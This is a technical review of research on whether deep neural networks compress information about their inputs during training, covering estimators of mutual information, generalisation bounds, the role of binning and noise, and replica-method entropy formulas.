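Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023), in *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, rejected other definitions of entropy for this purpose, because the account concerns Shannon's. They kept his definition and shrank the data instead. Their method, published at the ICLR conference in 2024, has four steps:

1. Add a little random noise to the output of every layer, during training as well as measurement, so that the mutual information is finite.
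2. Reduce each image to a few numbers with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer.
3. Reduce each layer's activations to a few numbers as well. Here they used principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions with the most variance.
4. Estimate entropies in the small space from the distances between neighbouring samples. Close neighbours indicate a high density and so a low entropy.

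If E stands for either reduction, the estimate is h(E(X)) + h(E(T)) − h(E(X),E(T)). They kept four numbers for the image and four for the layer, so they had to estimate entropies in at most eight dimensions instead of hundreds or thousands. The approach relies on the assumption that real images, despite their many pixels, vary in only a few ways.

A theorem gives conditions under which the reduction is harmless. Suppose that a smooth map can rebuild the original data exactly from the reduced version, never sends two codes to the same image, and doesn't flatten any region of codes into fewer dimensions. (It may break these smoothness conditions on a set of probability zero.) Then the reduced data have the same mutual information with any other variable as the original data. The proof is short. Let U be the reduced data, f the map that rebuilds the original, and α(U) the factor by which f stretches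 volume near U. For any other variable Y with a suitable distribution,

h(f(U)) = h(U) + E[log α(U)] and h(f(U)|Y) = h(U|Y) + E[log α(U)],

where E[·] is an average. Mutual information is the difference between the two entropies, so the stretching terms cancel. Butakov and colleagues also proved that a reduction may discard part of the data, provided that the discarded part is noise independent of everything else.

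Without such conditions, the reduction can destroy all the information, and they supplied the counterexample themselves. Let the data have two independent Gaussian coordinates. The first has variance 1 and no connection with Y, while the second has a smaller variance but correlates with Y. Reducing the data to one number by PCA keeps the first coordinate, because this minimises the average squared error. If the second coordinate has a correlation of 0.968 with Y, the data carry 2 bits about Y and the reduced data carry none. A stronger correlation makes the loss as large as one likes. (The covariance printed in the proof needs an extra factor for the amounts to come out right, but this doesn't affect the argument.)

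The conditions of the theorem do not seem to hold in Butakov and colleagues' main experiment. They cite an estimate that MNIST digits vary in about 12 or 13 ways, but they kept only four numbers for each image. They argue that between 3 and 10 are enough for the main features, but the counterexample shows that keeping the main features does not guarantee keeping the information. Since processing cannot increase information, the method estimates a lower bound on I(X;T), which can fall while the true value rises.

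They also derived an upper limit on the information lost through PCA, but it is loose. When a layer carries additive Gaussian noise of variance σ², discarding k directions loses at most (k/2) log₂(1 + v/σ²) bits, where v is the largest variance among the discarded directions, not counting the noise. Reducing 32 neurons to four numbers discards 28 directions. Even if v is only as large as σ², the limit is 14 bits.

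Butakov and colleagues got encouraging results on synthetic images with known mutual information, so they went on to train a convolutional network on MNIST for 300 epochs. The network had three convolutional layers and two ordinary ones, with a variant of ReLU as the activation function. The layers went through several phases of fitting and compression, and the number of phases seemed to vary from layer to layer. They found "no clear large-scale compression phase" and left open whether the original hypothesis holds.

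The timing also differed from the 2017 experiment, in which compression began when the training error was already small. In this experiment, the first compression happened as the network began to improve faster. If the pattern is general, compression may be part of learning the labels rather than a separate process that follows it. The evidence comes from a single small network, and Butakov and colleagues asked for further investigation before anyone relies on the connection.

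### 2023: a proof that links information to generalisation

Even a perfect measurement of compression would leave open whether it helps. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, addressed this with a bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's average loss on new examples and on its training examples. (The loss is the measure of error that training reduces.)

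Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues conjectured in 2019 that a small I(X;T) guarantees a small gap. Their argument treated the layers up to T as fixed in advance, but those layers are learned from the same examples. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues found a counterexample in 2020. A counterexample could arise if a layer memorised the training images and output the correct label, 0 or 1, for each of them, but output 0 for every other image. The layer would be extremely compressed, since it would carry at most one bit about the input, and it would be perfect on the training set but useless on other images.

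Kawaguchi and colleagues repaired the argument by adding a term for memorisation. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the gap is at most about

√((I(X;T|Y) + I(encoder; training set) + 1)/n),

where n is the number of training examples and the encoder is the part of the network up to layer T. The first term is the information that the layer carries about the input beyond what the label accounts for. In the deterministic networks of ordinary practice it equals I(X;T) − I(T;Y). The second term measures how much the learned encoder depends on the particular examples in the training set, and in the memorising layer it would be very large. The bound holds for every layer, so the layer with the smallest value gives the best guarantee.

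This bound is much better than Tishby and Zaslavsky's. Their limit on the error doubled with every extra bit about the input, whereas this one doubles only when the information roughly quadruples. It also penalises only information that is irrelevant to the label. But it is only an upper limit, and Kawaguchi and colleagues write that controlling the bottleneck is "not the only or necessary way" to control generalisation errors.

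They also responded to the complaint that analysts can get any result they like by choosing their bins. The bound remains valid for a binned layer if one adds a penalty for how much binning would change the network's loss. Widening the bins lowers the measured information but raises the penalty, so it can't make the guarantee arbitrarily good. However, this doesn't settle whether a layer compressed during training.

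Kawaguchi and colleagues trained 540 ResNets on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, batch size, training set and strength of L2 regularisation. They estimated the information in five layers of each network, from the input to the last hidden layer, by adding noise only for the analysis, and compared these estimates with the generalisation gap. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means that the networks have the same order on the measure as on the gap, and a linear correlation of 1 means that plotting one against the other gives a rising straight line.

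| Measure | Rank correlation with the gap in loss | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|
| I(X;T), average over layers | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| I(X;T), lowest layer | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Dependence of the whole network on the training set | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Both terms of the bound added, lowest layer | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The combined measure ranked the networks best, as the theory predicts, but information about the input ranked them almost as well. In another experiment, on 216 small networks with I(X;T) held roughly constant, all the correlations were much weaker, and the combined measure's correlation was only 0.41.

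The ResNet figures are probably the best evidence that information in hidden layers is related to generalisation in realistic classifiers. Chelombiev and colleagues found no significant correlation, but they compared a fall in information during training with accuracy in tiny networks, whereas Kawaguchi and colleagues compared the final amount of information with the generalisation gap in large ones. A network can end with little information without ever having lost any, so the ResNet correlation is compatible with training that has no compression phase. Regularisation might also reduce both the information and the gap without either causing the other.

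### 2025 and 2026: measuring something else

Instead of improving the estimate of I(X;T), one can replace it. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, built a new measure around synergy, the information that several inputs provide together but not separately. Their quantity leaves out the hidden layers and uses only the inputs, the network's prediction and the label. In place of I(X;T), it has the complexity term

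(1/2N) Σ [I(Xᵢ;Q) + I(X₋ᵢ;Q)].

Xᵢ is one of the N input features and X₋ᵢ is all the others together. Q combines the prediction with the label and gives extra weight to pairs that occur together more often than they would by chance. If the network is always right, Q is the prediction.

Suppose the input has two features, both fair coin flips, and two networks each predict their own label perfectly. One network's output copies the first coin, so its complexity is ¼(1 + 0 + 0 + 1) = 0.5 bits. The other's output records whether the coins differ, and its complexity is 0 because neither coin alone gives any information about that. Yet both outputs carry exactly one bit about the input. A fall in the new measure can therefore mean that a network has started relying on combinations of features, with no loss of information about the input. Westphal and colleagues proved that their objective is never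 below the original one when training accuracy is perfect, but that doesn't make a fall in one objective's complexity term evidence of a fall in the other's.

Using binning, Westphal and colleagues found compression with the new measure for five activation functions, including ReLU, whereas the standard measure showed it only for tanh. They also reported compression in ResNets of 20 to 110 layers trained on CIFAR-10, and in the language model BERT. For the ResNets, they reduced each image to 50 numbers, then used 30 bins for each number and 5,000 images. The formula requires the joint distribution of 49 of those numbers at a time, which has far more cells than there are images. If nearly every image has a cell to itself, the 49 numbers will seem to determine Q completely, and half of the complexity term will follow the entropy of Q.

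Westphal and colleagues repeated the work with two other estimators. One used kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each sample, and the other transformed each variable to make it Gaussian. The results for different activation functions mostly held, although with the second estimator the standard measure often showed compression too. The ResNet result did not hold, as neither estimator gave an interpretable pattern for either measure. Westphal and colleagues still consider the agreement across estimators strong support for their framework. That may be fair for the small networks, but only the binning estimates support the claim about large classifiers.

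*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, which Spiridonov and colleagues released in October 2026, gives up Shannon information in exchange for scale. A convolutional layer applies its filters to one small patch of its input at a time. Spiridonov and colleagues took one patch from each of 40,000 images, passed the patches through the layer, and fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct them from the layer's output. Recoverability is the fraction of the patches' variance that the decoder reconstructs on 8,000 further images:

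R² = 1 − (mean squared error)/(variance of the patches).

The amount of computation depends on the number of channels and the size of the filters, not on the size of the image. This made it possible to examine nine well-known classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, including VGG16, ResNet50 and EfficientNet-B0.

In seven of the nine networks, recoverability started near 1 and fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the last layer with filters larger than one pixel. Much of this drop comes from the architecture. A layer must lose information if it has fewer outputs than there are important directions in its input, and the ratio of these two numbers predicted recoverability more consistently than depth did. To isolate the effect of learning, Spiridonov and colleagues compared each trained layer with a random layer of the same shape. Across 13 networks, including four trained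 on smaller datasets, trained layers were less recoverable on average in 10. Most differences were small, ranging from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a ResNet18. Training therefore tends to make layers discard slightly more than random weights would. The comparison covers only finished networks and measures recovery of each layer's own input, so it cannot show whether training has a compression phase or how much of the original image remains.

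Spiridonov and colleagues checked their measure against cases where the information can be calculated exactly. In the first case, the inputs were black-and-white patches of 3 by 3 pixels, which have only 512 possible values. They passed these patches through many small encoders with added noise and calculated how much information remained. The rank correlation between this amount and recoverability was 0.97 with the best possible decoder but 0.85 with the linear decoder, the kind used in the main experiments. Agreement was worst in the most important comparison, between an encoder trained on a labelling task and a random one. The linear decoder picked the encoder with more information in only 68% of these pairs.

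The second check used Gaussian patches with the same covariances as real patches from four layers of a ResNet18. Because the filters were linear and the noise was Gaussian, the log-determinant formula from the previous section gives the exact mutual information. In 6 of 16 comparisons between trained and random filters, the filters with higher recoverability had lower mutual information. When random filters with the same singular values as the trained ones were compared with ordinary random filters, the ranking by recoverability was wrong in 13 of 15 cases.

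The cause is the same mismatch between variance and information as in Butakov and colleagues' counterexample. Suppose a patch has one direction with variance 100 and ten with variance 1, and the noise variance is 0.01. A layer that passes on only the first direction has a recoverability of 0.91 and carries 6.6 bits, while one that passes on only the other ten has a recoverability of 0.09 and carries 33 bits.

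A result from the exact Gaussian calculation favours the account. In all three layers after the first, the trained filters carried less information about their input than random filters did, at every noise level. In one layer with very little noise, the trained filters carried 206 bits and the random filters 261. The calculation leaves out ReLU, replaces real patches with Gaussian ones, and covers a single network.

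## The view that measured compression reflects the choice of bins or noise

Saxe and colleagues think that better estimators cannot settle whether ordinary networks compress. In such a network, I(X;T) is infinite, or constant if there are finitely many inputs, so analysts replace it with another quantity by choosing bins or adding noise, and an estimator can only approximate that replacement. If that choice produces the compression, even a perfect estimator will measure it. In the abstract of their 2018 ICLR paper, Saxe and colleagues attributed compression to the activation function. In the 2019 update, they added that the account's claims "reflect assumptions made to compute a finite mutual information metric".

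### A network with three neurons

Their argument starts from a network small enough to solve exactly. An input neuron receives a Gaussian number X with mean 0 and variance 1. A hidden neuron multiplies it by a weight w and applies an activation function f, giving h = f(wX), and a third neuron produces the output. The analyst divides the range of h into bins and records only the bin, T. Since X determines T, I(X;T) equals H(T). For tanh, the probability that h lands between the bin edges b and b′ is

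P(f⁻¹(b)/w ≤ X < f⁻¹(b′)/w),

where f⁻¹ undoes f. These probabilities come straight from the normal distribution, so there is nothing to estimate.

The table gives H(T) for tanh with 30 equal bins between −1 and 1, and for ReLU with bins of the same width that continue upwards without limit.

| Weight w | Tanh, bits | ReLU, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
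| 100 | 1.2 | 6.8 |

With a weight of 0.1, the tanh activations stay near zero and occupy only a few bins. With a weight of 1, they spread almost evenly over all 30. Larger weights push nearly every activation close to −1 or 1, so T gives little more than the sign of X, which is equally likely to be positive or negative and so carries 1 bit. With ReLU, the negative half of the inputs always lands in the zero bin, while the positive half spreads over more bins as the weight grows. Each doubling of a large weight adds about half a bit of information.

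In exact arithmetic, the tanh neuron never gives two different inputs the same activation. Even when w is 100, inputs of 0.5 and 0.6 produce different activations, but both fall in the top bin.

Tanh networks usually end up with large weights. Tanh is almost a straight line near zero, so a network with small weights can compute only a roughly linear function, and its weights must grow before it can learn anything more complicated. If a tanh network starts with small weights, its binned information is therefore likely to rise and then fall, whether or not the network is discarding irrelevant details. Saturation might also explain why training slows during the compression phase, since neurons on the flat parts of tanh pass back only small gradients.

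### Tanh and ReLU in larger networks

Saxe and colleagues reproduced the 2017 result using the original code. In the tanh network, the activations in the last three layers gathered in the top and bottom bins, as the small model predicts. When they switched the hidden layers to ReLU, a roughly constant share of the activations stayed at zero and the rest kept spreading out. The only layer that compressed was the output layer, which still used a function that flattens at both ends. Softsign, which flattens at both ends more gradually than tanh, produced modest compression, and softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, produced none.

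They then trained larger networks on MNIST, with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 1,024, 20, 20 and 20 neurons, and 10 outputs. This time they assumed Gaussian noise of variance σ² = 0.1 and used the upper bound

I(X;T) ≤ −(1/P) Σᵢ log[(1/P) Σⱼ exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²/(2σ²))],

where P is the number of images and hᵢ is the layer's activations for image i. The bound is 0 if all the images produce the same activations and log P if they are all far apart. The tanh network compressed again, and the ReLU network compressed only in its output layer.

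This result provides less evidence about modern classifiers than it might seem to. Saxe and colleagues kept three of the layers narrow because the estimator works better in few dimensions, and they trained each network only once. Geiger also observes that the ReLU estimates converged to log P, the ceiling at which an estimate stops being informative.

Saxe and colleagues also tested whether random updates cause compression. They trained networks either on one randomly chosen example at a time or on the whole training set at every update, which removes the randomness. The tanh networks compressed about equally under both methods, so random updates are not necessary for compression. The ReLU networks did not compress under either method.

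They also found a gap in the theory that random updates cause compression. According to that theory, diffusion makes the weights as random as the training error allows. But this randomness describes how the weights vary between training runs, while H(X|T) is the uncertainty about the input in a single trained network with fixed weights. There is no general reason why maximising the randomness of the weights should maximise H(X|T).

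Finally, they trained tanh networks on only 30% of the patterns in the 2017 task. These networks overtrained modestly, yet their layers continued to compress. Together, these networks and the linear students included examples of both good and bad generalisation, with and without compression. The overtrained networks show that one cannot infer good generalisation from a falling curve in the information plane. They don't prove that compression is useless, since they might have generalised even worse without it.

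### Moving the bins and rescaling the weights

All these experiments used some noise convention, so the finding that ReLU networks don't compress depends on the analyst's choices as much as the finding that tanh networks do. Saxe and colleagues address the convention in two further demonstrations.

In the first, they replaced bin edges spaced evenly between −1 and 1 with the tanh of evenly spaced numbers from −50 to 50, which crowds the edges towards −1 and 1. Because tanh is increasing, this is equivalent to using equal-width bins on the neuron's total input before tanh is applied. With the new bins, the information in the three-neuron model keeps rising as the weight grows, and most layers of the tanh network from the 2017 task no longer compress. The training and activations are the same as before, and the entropies are exact for either set of bins.

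One sensible reason to prefer equal bins is that the next layer receives the activations, not the inputs to tanh, and a difference of one millionth between two activations hardly affects that layer unless its weights are very large. But the claim is then about how much of a layer's information the next layer can easily use, rather than how much information the layer carries.

Computers round numbers, so a real network does have bins, but single-precision arithmetic is equivalent to about 2³² bins per neuron, compared with the 30 to 100 in these experiments. When Saxe and colleagues binned at full machine precision, the information in most layers stayed at 12 bits, enough to identify every pattern. Only the smallest layers, nearest the output of the tanh network, lost information, and only near the end of training, when activations were so close to −1 or 1 that the computer rounded them to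 the same number. Rounding therefore does lose some information, but it cannot account for thousands of epochs of compression.

The second demonstration uses a linear network that computes w₂w₁X. Dividing w₁ by a number c and multiplying w₂ by c leaves the output unchanged for every input, so the two networks generalise identically. But with assumed noise of variance σ², the hidden neuron's information is

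I(X;T) = ½ log₂(1 + w₁²/(c²σ²)).

If w₁ = 3 and σ² = 1, the information is 1.66 bits when c = 1, 0.5 bits when c = 3 and 4.91 bits when c = 1/10. The same rescaling works in a ReLU network, because dividing the input of a ReLU neuron by a positive number divides its output by that number. Since the information varies this much between networks that compute the same function, it can't by itself explain how well they generalise.

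The adaptive noise of Chelombiev and colleagues grows with the layer's largest activation, which removes much of this problem but not all of it. If we multiply the activations of a single ReLU neuron by 100 and divide its outgoing weights by 100, the network still computes the same function, but the assumed noise rises for the whole layer and can drown out the other neurons.

Noise added only in the analysis also breaks the rule that processing cannot increase information, because the noise assumed in one layer never reaches the next. Geiger describes an experiment by Schiemer and Ye in which a layer of 2 neurons fed a layer of 12. The binned estimate was higher for the wider layer throughout training, even though all its input came through the narrower one.

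### Putting the noise into the network

The noisy networks of Goldfeld and colleagues avoid these problems, because the noise belongs to the network rather than to the analysis. Each hidden layer computes

T_ℓ = f_ℓ(T_ℓ₋₁) + Z_ℓ,

where ℓ is the layer's number, f_ℓ is its usual computation and Z_ℓ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation β. The next layer receives the noisy activations, so processing can only lose information. Rescaling the weights is no longer harmless either: it weakens the signal relative to the noise, which changes how the network behaves.

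Such a network is useful only if it resembles an ordinary one. With little noise, its accuracy and activations were similar to those of the deterministic network. Too much noise made the two differ, with validation errors on MNIST rising from roughly 50 to 86 at β = 0.2 and to about 2,200 at β = 0.5. On this evidence, Goldfeld and Polyanskiy treat networks with a little noise as reasonable stand-ins for deterministic ones.

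To measure the information, Goldfeld and colleagues wrote it as h(T) minus the average of h(T|X=x) over the inputs x. They estimated h(T) in three steps:

1. Run many inputs through the network and record the layer's activations before its own noise enters.
2. Place a Gaussian bump of standard deviation β on each recorded point. The average of the bumps approximates the density of T.
3. Draw random points from this density and average the negative logarithm of the density at those points.

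For h(T|X=x), they ran the same input through the network many times, with fresh noise in the earlier layers, and then repeated the last two steps. The experimenters set the noise themselves, so they know how wide the bumps should be. For a layer of d neurons with activations between −1 and 1, the expected error with n samples is at most

(8cᵈ + d log(1 + 1/β²))/(4√n),

where c is a constant. The term cᵈ is the exponential cost that limits the method to narrow layers.

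They explained what drives compression using a single noisy tanh neuron with four inputs. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 have one label, and 3 has the other. The weight starts at zero, so all four inputs give the same activation and the neuron carries no information. As the weight grows, the activations separate, and once they are further apart than the noise, the neuron can carry up to 2 bits. Further growth pushes −3 and −1 together on the flat lower part of tanh. If they merge completely, the information drops to 1.5 bits, and then to 0.81 bits when 1 joins them. In the experiment, these drops occurred around epochs 1,000 and 10,000.

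The neuron compresses because inputs with the same label cluster so tightly that the noise makes them indistinguishable. With larger noise, the three inputs are never distinguishable, so the information only rises as the two classes separate.

The same thing happened in a noisy version of the 2017 network with β = 0.005. In the fifth layer, which has three neurons, information rose for the first 28 epochs as the activations spread out along a curve. It fell as they began to cluster from around epoch 80. Tanh eventually pushed the activations into opposite corners of the cube of possible values. Doubling β to 0.01 left only very mild compression, although the neurons still saturated and the activations still clustered. So even when the noise is part of the network, its level determines whether clustering appears as compression.

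Goldfeld and colleagues then added a penalty that kept the rows of each weight matrix close to perpendicular and of length 1. Most neurons then stayed off the flat parts of tanh, tight clusters did not form, and compression disappeared apart from small fluctuations early on. Test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the penalty. The penalty also prevented a rise in test loss, which began at around epoch 3,200 in the network without it, while the fourth and fifth layers were compressing. These results are evidence against the claim that compression is needed for good generalisation, although the penalty may have helped for other reasons.

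Activations can also cluster without saturation. A linear version of the network compressed too, as its activations formed clusters and passed into narrower layers. Goldfeld and colleagues also built a two-neuron example with leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers to a tenth of their size and never flattens out. The first neuron moved the inputs of one class to the negative side, where the spacing between them shrank enough for the noise to blur them together. The researchers chose the starting weights to illustrate the effect, so the example proves that compression can happen without saturation but doesn't show that it is common. Ordinary ReLU versions of the 2017 network showed almost no compression. Some activations gathered at zero, but others spread out towards large positive values, which offset the loss of information.

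Goldfeld and colleagues also used these experiments to explain what earlier researchers had been measuring. In the tanh, penalised and linear networks, they compared I(X;T) with the binned entropy H(Bin(T)), using bins ten times as wide as β. The values differed but rose and fell together. Activations occupy fewer bins when they cluster, so binned entropy tracks clustering, even in a deterministic network, where the true mutual information cannot change. In their view, the 2017 experiment therefore detected a real change in the network, clustering, that was mislabelled as a change in mutual information.

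However, binned entropy is a poor measure of clustering in wide layers. In a deterministic convolutional network trained on MNIST, it stayed at about 9.21 nats in every layer, the maximum for 10,000 images, even with only two bins per neuron. Yet the network was clustering its inputs. After one epoch, distances between images of the same digit were clearly separated from distances between images of different digits in the two fully connected layers. Binned entropy also fell slowly over the 128 epochs for most individual neurons in the third layer.

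### The reply from Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby answered the criticism in a later version of their 2017 paper, which the thesis reprints. Citing Chelombiev and colleagues, they attributed the ReLU result to the single range of bins and the fixed noise level, and argued that analysts must adapt the noise to each layer at every measurement.

This is a fair objection to the claim that ReLU networks don't compress, but it doesn't address the argument about bin edges, because the result still depends on the bins. Supporters still need an independent reason to think that a particular set of bins shows what information the network has discarded.

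Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also cited later studies as confirmation. Darlow and Storkey trained a second network to regenerate images from the layers of a ResNet, and used its success to calculate a lower bound on the information those layers held about the images. The bound rose briefly, then fell for longer. As it fell, the regenerated images varied more in details irrelevant to the class. Elad and colleagues found compression in ReLU networks on MNIST, but only with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

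Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby credit Goldfeld and colleagues with finding compression with both ReLU and linear activations. That work is weaker evidence, however, because its ReLU versions of the 2017 network showed almost no compression.

Elsewhere in the thesis, Shwartz-Ziv is more cautious, describing the measurements of compression as conflicting and the evidence linking compression to generalisation as mixed. Shwartz-Ziv leaves open whether poor estimators or loose theoretical bounds are responsible.

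Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's reply to the problem of invertible networks, which classify well without losing any information, comes close to the critics' position. They suggest that such networks gradually separate the relevant parts of the input from the irrelevant ones, so that the final step can discard the latter. This separation rearranges information without removing it, so if it is enough for good classification, the hidden layers do not need to compress.

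### What 20 studies measured

Geiger reviewed 20 studies of information planes in classifiers. Five found no compression and nine gave inconsistent results. Most of the studies took no position on whether compression causes good generalisation, but among those that did, more argued against a causal link than for one.

Geiger's main point is that these studies mostly don't contradict each other, because they measured different things. Two information planes made with different estimators are not comparable "despite identical axis labelling". The number of studies for and against compression is therefore weak evidence about whether networks compress.

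Most of the estimators are sensitive to the distance between activations. Binned entropy falls when activations move into the same bin. An estimate based on added noise falls when activations move closer together than the width of the noise. The similarity tables of Wickstrøm and colleagues behave in much the same way when images of one class move closer together and the classes move apart. Geiger calls this geometric compression and distinguishes shrinking, in which all the activations move closer together, from clustering, in which they gather into separate groups. With fixed bins or noise, either can lower the estimate. If the noise adapts to the size of the activations, clustering can still lower it but simple shrinking cannot.

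This explains several seemingly unrelated results. Weight decay keeps activations small, which is one reason Elad and colleagues saw compression only when they used it. Kirsch and colleagues found that a noisy ResNet18 went through a separate compression phase when training directly rewarded small or tightly grouped activations, and the phase seemed to disappear without that reward. Geiger finds the geometric explanation less clear for methods that use a second network to regenerate images from a layer, as Darlow and Storkey did, because the results depend on how well that network learns to use the layer.

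Estimates of label information can also be wrong, even though I(T;Y) is finite. If a network identifies ten equally common digits with 97% accuracy, every layer must contain about 3 bits of information about the label. Fang and colleagues reported this accuracy for one of their networks but estimated only about 1 bit in its last layer. Geiger suspects that they assumed too much noise or had too little data.

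Geiger still considers the information plane useful because it summarises the geometry of a whole layer in two numbers. But Geiger concludes in the review that neither a loss of input information nor geometric compression appears necessary for good generalisation.

### Clustering without losing information

Clustering can therefore be real even if no information disappears. For example, a layer might place every photograph of a cat within a millionth of one point and every photograph of a dog within a millionth of another. With ordinary bins and equal numbers of each animal, the layer would appear to carry one bit of information. But a later layer could subtract the centre of the cat cluster, multiply the result by a million and separate the individual cat photographs again. In a noisy network, the noise would be much larger than these differences, so no later layer could recover them.

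In a deterministic network, the true mutual information between the input and a layer doesn't change during training, so any measured loss of information comes from the bins. For a claim about clustering, the bin width sets the scale at which the analyst looks for clusters. A researcher can report that scale, try several others and check the distances between activations directly. Binned compression can therefore be evidence that training has reorganised a layer, although Saxe and colleagues are right that it is not evidence of lost information.

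This reorganisation does not necessarily improve generalisation. Geiger thinks it plausible that clustering by class is sufficient for good classification, though the penalised network of Goldfeld and colleagues reached 98% accuracy without tight clusters. The bound of Kawaguchi and colleagues may connect clustering to generalisation, because it includes a penalty for binning that would change the network's loss. When activations form tight clusters by class, replacing each one with the centre of its bin should hardly affect the predictions, so the penalty should be small and the low binned information would help tighten the bound. The bound's separate term for memorisation would still apply.

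## The view that the account should be tested in nonlinear networks whose entropy can be calculated

The experiments so far used nonlinear networks with some narrow layers, large linear networks, or large nonlinear networks with estimators that nobody could check directly. Gabrié and colleagues tried to fill this gap. They point out that even when a layer's exact distribution is known, calculating its entropy is usually #P-complete, which means that no known method can do it efficiently. So they restricted the networks instead of looking for an estimator that works on any network. Their networks have nonlinear activation functions and layers of up to 2,500 neurons, but the weights are random enough for a formula to give the entropy without sampling.

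### The replica formula

Randomness helps for the same reason that a physicist can calculate the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. In a wide layer with random weights, each neuron's summed input is the total of many small contributions, so it is close to Gaussian, and no neuron is special. The layer's entropy then depends on a few averages. The formula needs the inputs to be independent of one another, and it makes three assumptions about the network:

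1. The layers are very wide, and the ratios between their widths stay fixed as they grow.
2. Each weight matrix is orthogonally invariant, which means that rotating its inputs or outputs gives an equally likely matrix. Such a matrix is a product USV, where U and V are uniformly random rotations and S is a diagonal matrix of singular values, which can be anything.
3. The matrices of different layers are independent.

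The replica method, which gives the formula its name, comes from the physics of disordered materials. Entropy is minus the average of log p, where p is the probability of the layer's output. Averaging a logarithm over random weights is hard, but averaging a power is easier, and the two are related by

E[log p] = limit of (E[pʳ] − 1)/r as r goes to 0.

When r is a whole number, pʳ describes r copies, or replicas, of the network with the same weights and the same output, and physicists know how to average it. They then assume the answer holds for every r and let r shrink to zero. This step is not rigorous, but its results have often been exact.

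The simplest case is a single layer with n inputs and m neurons, so that there are α = m/n neurons per input. The weights are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/n, and the inputs have mean square ρ. As n grows, the entropy per input, H(T)/n, approaches the value of

φ(a, v) = α H(t|ξ; v) + I(x; x + ξ₀/√a) − ½av

at a stationary point, where small changes in a or v leave φ unchanged. If there are several such points, the lowest value is the right one. Here x is a single input, t is the output of a single neuron, and ξ and ξ₀ are standard Gaussian numbers.

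The number v is the average squared error that remains when someone who knows the weights guesses each input from the layer's output. For this person, part of a neuron's summed input is predictable and part is not:

z = √(ρ − v) ξ + √v ξ′,

where ξ′ is another standard Gaussian number. H(t|ξ; v) is the entropy of the neuron's output when ξ is known and ξ′ is not. The number a is the strength of the evidence about one input. Seeing the whole layer is as informative about x as seeing x with Gaussian noise of variance 1/a, and the second term is the information in that noisy view.

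The terms of φ add up to the entropy of the layer, which we can see by reading the neurons one at a time. The entropy is the sum of each neuron's entropy given the neurons already read. The first neurons are harder to predict than the last because we know less about the input when we read them. The first term of φ treats every neuron as if it were read last, so it is too small. The other two terms make up the difference, which is never negative.

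At the stationary point, v must equal the error in guessing x from x + ξ₀/√a, and a must equal 2α times the rate at which H(t|ξ; v) grows with v. For linear neurons with noise of variance 1, Gaussian inputs with variance 1, and m = n, these conditions become v = 1/(1 + a) and a = 1/(1 + v), so a = v = 0.618. Subtracting the entropy of the noise from φ leaves 0.42 bits of information per input, which is also what the log-determinant formula gives for a very wide Gaussian matrix. Switching to ReLU changes only H(t|ξ; v), which still involves just one neuron.

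Two extensions lead to the full formula. The first covers orthogonally invariant weights that are not Gaussian. For these, φ also contains a function of the singular values, and each layer needs four numbers instead of two. The second covers several layers. The inputs to the second layer are the outputs of the first, so they are not independent, and the term for information about a single input is replaced by the entropy of the first layer's output with some noise added. Computing that entropy is another one-layer problem, to which the same formula applies. Repeating this step down to the input gives a function of 4ℓ numbers for layer ℓ, so the third layer needs 12 numbers, however many neurons it has.

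Gabrié and colleagues find the stationary points by going through the layers repeatedly and updating each number from the others. They start from more than one set of values and keep the lowest result. The procedure usually works, but they have not proved that it always converges.

### What mathematicians have proved

The formula is exact for linear networks with Gaussian inputs and independent weight matrices. For a single nonlinear layer, *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017) proves the formula for almost every activation function, if the individual weights are independent. *The Mutual Information in Random Linear Estimation Beyond i.i.d. Matrices* (2018) proves it for a single linear layer with a large class of orthogonally invariant weights.

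Gabrié and colleagues add a proof of the formula for two nonlinear layers with independent Gaussian weights. They gradually turn the two-layer problem into simpler problems with known answers, and show that the entropy changes as the formula predicts. The theorem assumes bounded inputs and smooth, bounded activation functions, but they explain how to relax these conditions.

Chen and Xia (2021), in *Free energy of multi-layer generalized linear models*, extended the result to any number of layers. Their proof adds one layer at a time. The answer for the shallower network is the starting condition of an equation, and the solution of that equation is the answer for the deeper network. The weights must still be Gaussian. The activation functions must be bounded and smooth, which rules out ReLU, although Chen and Xia believe weaker conditions would be enough.

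These theorems apply to networks with random weights, such as an ordinary network before training. Once training changes the singular values, the weights are no longer Gaussian, and the formula for several nonlinear layers is a conjecture. Reeves (2017) derived a formula for the same class of networks in *Additivity of Information in Multilayer Networks via Additive Gaussian Noise Transforms*, using a different method that avoids some of the replica method's most doubtful assumptions. Gabrié and colleagues conjecture that the two formulas are equivalent. That makes an error less likely, but the second derivation isn't rigorous for nonlinear networks either.

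A proof for several nonlinear layers with general orthogonally invariant weights still seems to be missing. Researchers are still studying simpler models with such weights, as in *Random linear estimation with rotationally-invariant designs* (2022) and *Optimal Estimation in Orthogonally Invariant Generalized Linear Models* (2026).

### USV-layers

The proofs no longer apply after training, and neither do their assumptions, because all the layers learn from the same examples and their weights do not stay independent. Gabrié and colleagues dealt with this by restricting what training can change. In their USV-layers, U and V are fixed random rotations, and gradient descent changes only the singular values in S. The directions in one layer therefore remain unrelated to those in the next.

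This doesn't quite guarantee that the assumptions hold, because the singular values of different layers could still become correlated. Gabrié and colleagues found that the formula stayed accurate throughout training in linear networks, where the exact answer is available. They assumed that it also stays accurate in nonlinear networks.

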